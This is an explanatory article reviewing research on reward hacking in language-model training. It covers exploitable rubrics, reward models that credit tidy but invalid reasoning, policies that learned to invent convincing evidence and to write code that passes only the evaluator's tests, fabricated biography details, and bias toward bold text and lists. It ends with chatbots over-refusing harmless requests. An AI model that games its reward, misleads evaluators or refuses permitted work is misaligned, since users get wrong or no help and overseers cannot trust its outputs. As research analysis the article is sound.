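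These gains are useful, but quality still declined. In that science run, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so the main benefit was a slower decline. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the medical policy did slightly worse than with no dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a unit, which improved the results further for every model size.

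Dropout should do little against an answer that claims to meet every criterion. If the judge accepts the claim, the answer gets full marks whichever criteria remain. Dropout also can't add criteria missing from the rubric. The stronger judge used rubrics too, so these experiments can't measure how much quality the policies lost in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

### Repairing the rubric before training

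Missing criteria need a different remedy. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric required only that the answer name the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also required the correct location.

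The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, 3.1 percentage points more often than rubrics from the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came mostly from better criteria. Having the model write defective answers also helped, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those adjusted for length or style. *Rubric Armor* acknowledges that this is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The paper didn't measure how often the judge gave false credit during training, or whether quality eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

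Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested generated rubrics more directly, on questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question demanded the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials and gave no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the lack of trials as a probability of 0.0% and gave credit for that figure. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why the evidence couldn't settle the question scored 36.

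Across 150 such tasks, rubrics from eleven models were exploitable in 8% to 26% of cases, meaning that a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the rates were 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to match a prepared statement of what the evidence supported were never exploited on those 45 tasks. The model that checked for dishonesty used the same statement, which makes this result less impressive, but it still suggests that the fault lay in the generated rubrics and not in the tasks.

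Asking the models to reward faithful use of evidence didn't remove the problem. On the difficult tasks, the exploited share fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5. Only Sonnet's fall was larger than chance would easily explain, and even that is doubtful after allowing for three comparisons.

The rates also depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues used the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only that model. The measured rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker could also read the rubric, while a policy in training has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. So the rates show that a rubric has weaknesses, but they don't predict how often a policy will find them in training.

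## Why does plausible but unsound reasoning score well?

Recognising the look of a good argument takes less work than checking an argument, which requires testing each step against the question and the steps before it. If most good-looking arguments in the training data are sound, a reward model can score well by learning the look.

Training labels rarely correct a reward model's preference for plausible but unsound reasoning, because most of them come from people in a hurry, who overlook subtle errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) notes that establishing whether an answer is correct usually takes experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.

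A reward model can learn to rely on visible faults instead of checking the reasoning, even when every label is correct. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with one right solution and one wrong one. In 80 pairs, the wrong solution has a visible fault, such as a contradiction or an abrupt ending. In the other 20, it looks as good as the right one. A reward model that detects only visible faults gets the 80 pairs right and performs at chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. Learning to check the reasoning would add at most 10 percentage points. But a policy trained on this reward model learns to remove the visible faults, and once all its wrong solutions look tidy, the reward model does no better than chance at telling them from right ones.

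### One bad step in a tidy solution

A cyclist rides 30 km to a town at 15 km/h and returns by the same road at 10 km/h. What is her average speed for the whole trip? Here is a flawed solution:

1. The ride out takes 30 / 15 = 2 hours.
2. The ride back takes 30 / 10 = 3 hours.
3. Her average speed is (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5 km/h.
4. This is between 10 and 15 km/h, as it should be, so the answer is 12.5 km/h.

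Step 3 is invalid. The cyclist covers 60 km in 5 hours, so her average speed is 12 km/h. Averaging the two speeds gives them equal weight, although she spends longer at the slower one.

Apart from the error, the solution has nearly everything that usually accompanies a correct one. It copies the numbers correctly from the question, the arithmetic on every line is right, the units match, and the conclusion follows from the line above it. It includes a check, which the wrong answer passes. It also states its answer plainly, which by itself raises the score many reward models give.

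To find the mistake, a scorer has to notice that the solution never uses the times from the first two steps, or multiply 12.5 km/h by 5 hours and get 62.5 km instead of 60. Replacing step 3 with 60 / 5 = 12 corrects the reasoning but hardly changes how the solution looks. A reward model that gives both versions about the same score is not checking the reasoning.

### Do reward models need the question?

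In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. One scores whole solutions and the other three score each step, though the researchers used only the last step's score. They generated many solutions to mathematics problems, altered the input to the reward model, and measured how much the score changed.

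They removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In other tests they kept the solution intact but put random numbers into the question or swapped in a different question. They never reordered the steps.

Removing the question generally changed reward models' scores least, and removing all the solution steps changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question affected scores more than deleting the question, especially on school mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and hardly need to understand the problem.

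If a score didn't depend on the question, a policy could earn reward by solving an easier problem. For example, it could correctly work out how long the ride home takes when asked for the cyclist's average speed over the whole trip. The best-of-N results are the most useful test of this because they show whether the reward model still picks correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for the first column, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them for the other two.

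| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | Llama 8B scoring steps, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps missing | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of steps missing | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
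| A different question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

In the first column, selection adds only about 2 points, so any change would be hard to see. The results for the Llama reward models are more informative. These models kept roughly three quarters of the gain from selection when the question was removed, but lost all of it when they were given the wrong question.

The swap would not have affected a reward model that ignored the question. But a perfect checker would also have lost the gain, because every solution is equally wrong for the new question. A perfect checker's scores would also change when the numbers are altered, since a solution that starts from 30 km is wrong if the question now puts the town 47 km away. The researchers measured only the size of the change, so it isn't clear how often the score moved in the right direction.

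A simple explanation for the small effect of deleting the question is that a solution often reveals its question. The cyclist's solution shows that she rode 30 km each way at two different speeds and that the problem asks for the average. Xu and colleagues didn't test for this. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, addressed a similar worry in a different experiment by removing paraphrases of the question from the reasoning. The same step would make the deletion test more convincing. If a reward model still ranked solutions well without the question or any restatement of it, it would have to be relying on something like style.

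None of the changes introduced an invalid step, either. The experiments show that these reward models rely heavily on whether a solution is complete and respond when it doesn't match the question. They don't show how often the models accept an argument like the cyclist's, so the title is stronger than the evidence supports.

### When people judged the arguments

Wen and colleagues asked whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from LMArena. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The researchers gave it a reward of 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and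 0 otherwise, to imitate the few simple tests that people tend to write.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the full story and three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

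| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the specific reward model, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

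After training, the model's arguments no longer had the obvious faults. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, whereas afterwards it defended the same option throughout. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more relevant and convincing. One included economic statistics that a reader cited as the reason for agreeing. The model's programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

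### A dispute about the missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. Their input was the question, the two options and the argument, so they couldn't check whether a quotation was real. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that average about 5,000. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions lacked enough information to answer the question.

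Under those conditions the policy can do little except guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the experiment with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, and accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose. When they then supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

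They attribute the original result to the missing text, but one of their own runs shows that this is only part of the explanation. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right, but the newer model or the reasoning prompt must account for some of the difference. They count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, while the broader definition used here also includes runs where reward rises and accuracy stays near chance.

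Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many developers shorten long inputs, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard RLHF and didn't mention either restriction.

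The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained after their fixes were more persuasive. They found a milder form of the same problem in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of that result. The story experiments are therefore best read as evidence about scorers that can't see the source and so can reward only how good an argument looks. When the scorer can check answers against it, the critics' run suggests that a policy may score higher by answering correctly.

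### Invented details in biographies

Giving the scorer the facts doesn't help if the reward still pays too much for detail. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. One language model extracted up to 20 factual claims from each paragraph, and another checked them against the start of the person's Wikipedia page. The main parts of the reward were:

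- detail, the number of claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1
- correctness, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported
- quality, a general score from an LLM judge

The researchers deliberately gave detail twice the weight of the other two. During training, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, averaged over ten runs. The policy filled its biographies with exact dates, names of institutions and lists of examples. Many of these were invented, but they were often loosely based on the person's real life, which made them plausible.

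Multiplying the average scores gives rough claim counts. Before training, a biography contained about 4.5 claims, of which about 1 had support. Afterwards it contained about 14.4, of which about 1.6 had support, so the number of unsupported claims rose from about 3.5 to almost 13. At double weight, the extra detail added 1.32 to the reward, while the loss of correctness subtracted only 0.12.

With equal weights, the trained model scored 0.37 for detail and 0.49 for correctness, or about 2.7 supported claims out of 5.6. Reducing the weight on detail therefore produced more supported claims. True details would have scored even higher than invented ones under either set of weights, but such a small model may not have learned enough of them.

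"Unsupported" doesn't always mean false, because the checker was given only the first 2,000 tokens of each Wikipedia page. That limit can't easily explain the fall in correctness, though, since it also applied before training. The LLM judge's quality score, which was supposed to account for accuracy, fell only from 0.47 to 0.39, even though nearly nine in ten claims lacked support after training.

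### Should the reward go to the answer or to the steps?

The obvious remedy is to reward correct answers directly. When Wen and colleagues replaced their imperfect rewards with this one, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, so the cyclist's 12.5 km/h would get no reward even if the solution looked tidy.

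But such an outcome reward doesn't depend on how the policy got its answer. Suppose the cyclist instead rides for two hours at each speed. She covers 50 km in 4 hours, so 12.5 km/h is now correct, and a policy that always averages speeds earns full reward. If most of the training questions are like this one, training strengthens the unsound rule of always averaging speeds.

Yu and colleagues studied how outcome rewards affect a model's written reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer, and measured its reasoning in two ways.

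The first measure asks whether the model needs its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had eventually given:

causal importance = average over all cut-off points k of JS(p_k, p_full)

Here p_k is the probability after k tokens, p_full is the probability after the complete reasoning, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when p_k and p_full are equal. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and that probability never changes, causal importance is zero, and the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

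The second measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. GPT-4o-mini received the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, for instance, the model gave the right result more often while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning probably decayed because those tasks didn't require it. On tasks where at least one measure stayed high, accuracy was about 18 points higher after training with reasoning than after training without it.

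Yu and colleagues largely prevented the decay. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model. Sufficiency then rose to about 0.65 during reinforcement learning, while it stayed below 0.1 without the examples. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. If a policy needed its written steps to reach 12.5 km/h, the cyclist's solution would have high causal importance. If GPT-4o-mini followed those steps, it would get 12.5 with or without the question, so the solution would also count as sufficient. A policy rewarded for both could learn to write clear but wrong arguments that it does use to reach its answers.

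Process reward models address validity more directly by scoring each step. They can mark down a flawed third step, for example, without lowering the scores of the first two. The table compares this approach with the alternatives.

| Reward | The cyclist's solution | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the final answer | Earns nothing | Whether a right answer came from sound reasoning |
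| A learned model scores the whole solution | May score well | Any error that doesn't change how the solution looks |
| A learned model scores each step | Loses credit if the model spots step 3 | Steps that only look valid, and whether the policy used them |

Scoring each step leaves less room for an error to go unnoticed, but the scorer is still a learned model and may accept "(15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5" because the arithmetic is correct. To reject that step, it has to apply the definition of average speed and refer back to the times. Xu and colleagues' experiments can't show how well step scorers do this, because they used only the score at the last step.

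Developers also have to combine the step scores into one reward. Suppose a solution has two valid steps that score 0.99 and 0.98 and an invalid third step that scores 0.30. The average is 0.76. If the policy adds five trivial but correct steps that score 0.99 each, the average rises to 0.90, although the solution is still wrong. Using the lowest score as the reward removes the benefit of padding, but then a single mistaken low score gives a sound solution a low reward, and such mistakes are more likely in longer solutions.

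## Do familiar formatting and style earn unearned credit?

Reward models often give extra credit for formatting, especially bold text. They may also favour writing that resembles a particular language model's, though the evidence for that is weaker.

Formatting is easier to isolate than reasoning because a program can remove it without changing a word. Most chatbots format their answers in Markdown, which uses asterisks around a phrase to make it bold and a hash mark to start a heading. Deleting these marks produces a counterfactual pair without the side effects of having a language model rewrite the answer.

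### Same words, different formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers from several open language models and removed one kind of formatting at a time, making 200 pairs for each kind. The table shows how often GPT-4 and four open preference models chose the formatted version, counting ties as half.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
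| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All five favored bold, but they differed on emojis and links. (The paper's breakdown of wins and ties implies 71% for GPT-4 on lists, not 75.8%.) OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove other biases. It favors bold less than FsfairX does, but it favors lists more. The result for links is harder to interpret, because a link can contain information that the reader needs.

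Bold text could also outweigh small differences in quality. In one example, two answers gave the correct length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 chose the one with more rigorous notation. When the researchers bolded parts of the other answer, GPT-4 chose that one instead.

The evidence about people is less direct because nobody showed them these pairs. In votes from LMArena, winning answers contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often than losing ones, but the winning answers might also have had better content. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger than people's, and that people didn't share its preference for emojis and links.

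### A few hundred biased pairs

To test how easily a reward model learns such a preference, the researchers started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted all examples that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that format and always labelled the formatted one as better.

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose list |
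|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 500 pairs (0.7% of 71,600) were enough to have this effect. They probably had so much influence because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, so the reward model could fit the label only by rewarding the format. The deletions had also removed any examples that might have contradicted the new ones. In ordinary data, formatted winners would also differ from the losers in content, so a similar number of them would probably have a smaller effect.

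Best-of-N selection with a reward model biased towards both bold and lists raised the share of answers with bold from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The researchers also trained a policy that rarely used bold, with three methods.

| Training method | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | School mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
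| Direct preference optimization, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| Direct preference optimization, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |

In the one-round method, the starting model writes all the answers, so few contain bold. With three rounds, the policy writes new answers each round, and once bold becomes more common, the reward model has more chances to favour it. The three-round run used no more reward-model scores than the one-round run, so extra feedback didn't cause the difference.

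In the best-of-N and one-round experiments, both formats became more common even with the reward model trained without the added pairs, so those pairs weren't the only cause. The mathematics results show that the policies didn't simply get worse. Their win rates on AlpacaEval also rose, but GPT-4 judges that benchmark, so its own bias toward bold text may explain part of the gain.

### Do newer reward models still do this?

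RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers, presents each answer in three styles, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes as short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. A scorer that judges only content should pick the right answer equally often whether the right or the wrong answer has the richer style.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Their accuracy was 84% to 92% when the right answer had the richer style, 73% to 76% when the styles matched, and 34% to 54% when the wrong answer had the richer style.

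This gap combines the effects of length and formatting. To isolate formatting, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of texts with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They then used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that responded to the difference. Switching off ten of those features reduced the average gap between the best and worst conditions from about 42 points to 30, while accuracy with matching styles fell by only 1 point. Markdown therefore seems to cause a substantial part of the gap, and length and detail may cause much of the rest.

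Real votes suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected LMArena pairs in which people chose the shorter answer and that answer had no more Markdown than the other. Five reward models agreed with those choices only 20% to 51% of the time. But selecting pairs by how people voted makes low agreement more likely. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer, formatted answer in every pair. A reward model that correctly predicts the majority would disagree with every vote in this test, because only the minority's votes are kept.

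A direct comparison with people avoids this problem. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. Four of five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human result. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the larger gaps are convincing and the smallest is less so. The result contrasts with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people liked structured answers about as much as reward models did. The two studies used different questions and changed the answers in different ways, so neither gives a general figure for how much people value formatting.

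### How a public ranking adjusts for style

Public chatbot rankings have a related problem, since users may vote for an answer because of its presentation. LMArena addressed this in 2024 by adding length and Markdown to the statistical model behind its ranking. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the same idea to Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The lead author works for Compar:IA.

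Their method extends the Bradley-Terry formula. With one formatting feature, it becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in formatting)

The model estimates γ and each chatbot's strength together from all the votes. A chatbot that wins partly by using a lot of bold gets a lower strength estimate, because the last term explains some of its wins. The table shows how much the odds of winning change when a feature increases by one standard deviation, based on 137,113 votes.

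| Feature | Estimated alone | Estimated with the other formats |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

The estimates shrink because these features tend to appear together. When the statistical model includes only headings, their estimated effect includes some of the effect of nearby bold text. After Zilinskas and colleagues added length, vocabulary and sentence structure to the model, the estimate for bold text fell to 11.0%, and the effect of lists was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

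Adjusting for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places. But comparisons with other benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. If more capable chatbots also choose more helpful formatting, the adjustment removes some credit they deserve. The researchers therefore recommend publishing both rankings.

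A reward model can match people's average preference for bold and still lead the policy to use far more of it. An 11% increase in the odds of being preferred corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.10. With β at 0.1, that bonus would nearly triple the policy's odds of producing an answer with the extra bold rather than an equally good one without it.

### Familiar writing

A writing style can also be familiar in ways that no program can simply delete, such as typical phrases and sentence patterns. *One Bias After Another* measured this familiarity by asking whether one language model finds an answer more likely than other models do:

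s = log probability of the answer / length in bytes

relative fit = s for one model − median s for the other models

Suppose a model gives a 1,000-byte answer a log probability of −500, or −0.50 per byte, and the median for the other models is −0.56 per byte. The relative fit is the difference, +0.06, so the answer suits this model's style better than theirs. Subtracting the median corrects for plain, predictable text, which is likely under every model.

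The study used ten language models and 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, then correlated relative fit with the scores from five reward models. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12, but some were much larger. The table shows four of the ten language models.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
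| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with relative fit. This is 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and about 14% for 0.37, the largest in the table. Most of the variation is therefore unrelated to resemblance to any one model.

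Even a weak correlation between reward and relative fit can still have a larger effect when reward is used to select answers. If both are roughly normally distributed and the correlation holds among answers to the same prompt, keeping the highest-reward answer of 16 would raise the average relative fit by 1.77 standard deviations times the correlation. The average kept answer would then fit the model's style better than about 57% of the original answers if the correlation were 0.1, and better than about 74% if it were 0.37.

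The experiment doesn't show that style causes the higher scores. A capable language model may assign higher probability to good answers than weaker models do, in which case relative fit partly measures quality. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, which the same paper warns against when discussing length. Tests with several other definitions of relative fit gave similar results but don't address either problem. A better test would compare scores for the same content written in two models' styles.

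### Should the reward model and policy share a family?

Developers often build the reward model from the same base model as the policy. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier findings that RLHF works better when the two share a base model, and that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher.

There are two plausible reasons. A reward model may judge the policy's answers more accurately because its base model already represents that kind of text well, or it may simply score familiar phrasing higher. Either would make the reward rise during training, but only the first would improve the quality of the answers.

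The correlations don't clearly show that reward models favour their own model family. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B. Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the style of Llama 3.1 8B over that of Qwen3-8B, which is in its own family. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so their similar results may come from the preference data. If many preferred answers in that data came from certain language models, a reward model could learn to favour their style whatever its base model.

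### The position of the right option

Reward models can also favour a multiple-choice option because of its position. *One Bias After Another* tested this by moving the correct option through positions A to D and recording how often each reward model scored it highest.

The paper summarises the variation in accuracy across positions as 2% to 28%. In its detailed results, the standard deviation ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 for DeBERTa on school mathematics. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first over the last.

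The bias also appeared when the question listed the options in an ordinary sentence. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between questions that listed the correct option first and those that listed it last. On BigBench, another set of questions, its accuracy did not differ.

A policy can learn to choose an option because of its position in the user's question, even though it can't change the order. If someone asks whether to travel by train, bus or taxi, a reward model that favours the first option rewards the policy for recommending the train, even if the bus is better. This would matter most when the policy is about equally likely to choose any of the options, because a small difference in reward could then determine its answer. The study didn't train a policy to test this.

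Removing position-related directions from reward models' activations helped some models much more than others. On school mathematics, it reduced DeBERTa's standard deviation from 27.7 points to 4.3 but left Skywork-Llama-8B's almost unchanged at 7.7.

### When formatting is part of the answer

A table is usually easier to use than a paragraph for comparing three phone contracts by price, data allowance and length. Numbered steps help a cook keep their place in a recipe, and a code block preserves the indentation that some programs need. The same formatting would be out of place in a letter of condolence. A reward model should therefore credit formatting when it helps with the task, which a fixed penalty on formatting can't do.

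Suppose a table makes an answer to a comparison question 0.5 points better and an answer to a casual question no better, but the reward model adds 1 point to both. Subtracting 1 point from every answer with a table corrects the casual answer but also removes the 0.5 points the comparison deserved. Subtracting 0.5 corrects the comparison but leaves the casual answer 0.5 points too high. The correction therefore has to depend on the prompt, as it does for length.

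Crude corrections can do much more damage. Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the reward models' activations. For one Skywork model, accuracy rose from 47% to 82% when the wrong answer had the richer style, but fell from 89% to 21% when the right answer did. The model had started to score plainer answers higher. Its accuracy also fell when both answers had the same style, from 75% to 54%, so the subtraction had also removed information about content.

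Deleting formatted examples from the training data also has drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold or lists, they lost 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either format, but accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also found that deletion substantially lowered performance on RewardBench.

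Zhang and colleagues did better by adapting ODIN's method, which puts the unwanted signal in a separate output. Bold was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made its correlation with the score unstable. They grouped the pairs with bold together and skipped the correction for batches without bold. The reward model then chose bold 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, and it scored 72.8% accuracy on the harder chat questions.

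But that accuracy test left out pairs in which only one answer contained bold or a list, so it couldn't show whether the correction had also removed deserved credit. A 50% win rate is also the wrong target for prompts like the recipe, where formatting helps the reader. A fuller test would include both prompts where people find the formatting useful and ones where they find it distracting, and check that the reward model's preference changes between them.

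## When does a refusal earn reward it does not deserve?

A refusal earns undeserved reward when the reward model scores it above a safe, helpful answer that the language model could have given. Some reward models do this, while others score harmful answers above warranted refusals.

A shopkeeper might ask a chatbot which common shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief might ask for the same list, but the shopkeeper has a good reason to want it, and it is easy to write an answer that helps with prevention. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, which it credits to OpenAI, as a borderline case that a model should answer. Declining would be over-refusal, which is refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. XSTest, an older set of 250 handwritten harmless prompts, contains clearer cases, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

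### Why alarming words favour refusal

Developers teach models to refuse by pairing alarming prompts with refusals. Most requests in such data that mention killing or bombs are harmful, so a scorer can do well by favoring refusals whenever alarming words appear, regardless of what the user wants. This shortcut fails on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

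Suppose labellers preferred the refusal in 900 of 1,000 pairs with alarming prompts. A reward model that responds only to the alarming words fits these labels by scoring refusals ln(900/100) ≈ 2.2 points higher. The shopkeeper's question contains similar words, so refusing it earns the same 2.2 points. If the starting model refuses that question 5% of the time, training raises the rate to 32% with β = 1 and to 81% with β = 0.5.

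Nonviolent words can trigger refusal too. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a harmless message from someone who says they are proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B declined to respond because its reply might seem discriminatory. A newer version, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

### Chatbots that refuse too much

There is plenty of evidence that chatbots refuse harmless requests. To build OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one as several harmless requests that still looked alarming. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

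On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the harmless prompts and a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. Newer models generally refused less. By then XSTest had become too easy, and Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its prompts properly.

Some of the refusals may have been justified. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful, or roughly 1,450 of the 80,000. They say the starting share was below 10%, so the real number should be smaller. But models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so choosing prompts that several models had refused could concentrate the remaining harmful prompts in the harder subset.

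Over-refusal also affects ordinary professional work. A court that needs a violent threat translated can't use a refusal. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), LLM judges found that models declined 6.4% of translation tasks and 7.2% of summarisation tasks for content or ethical reasons.

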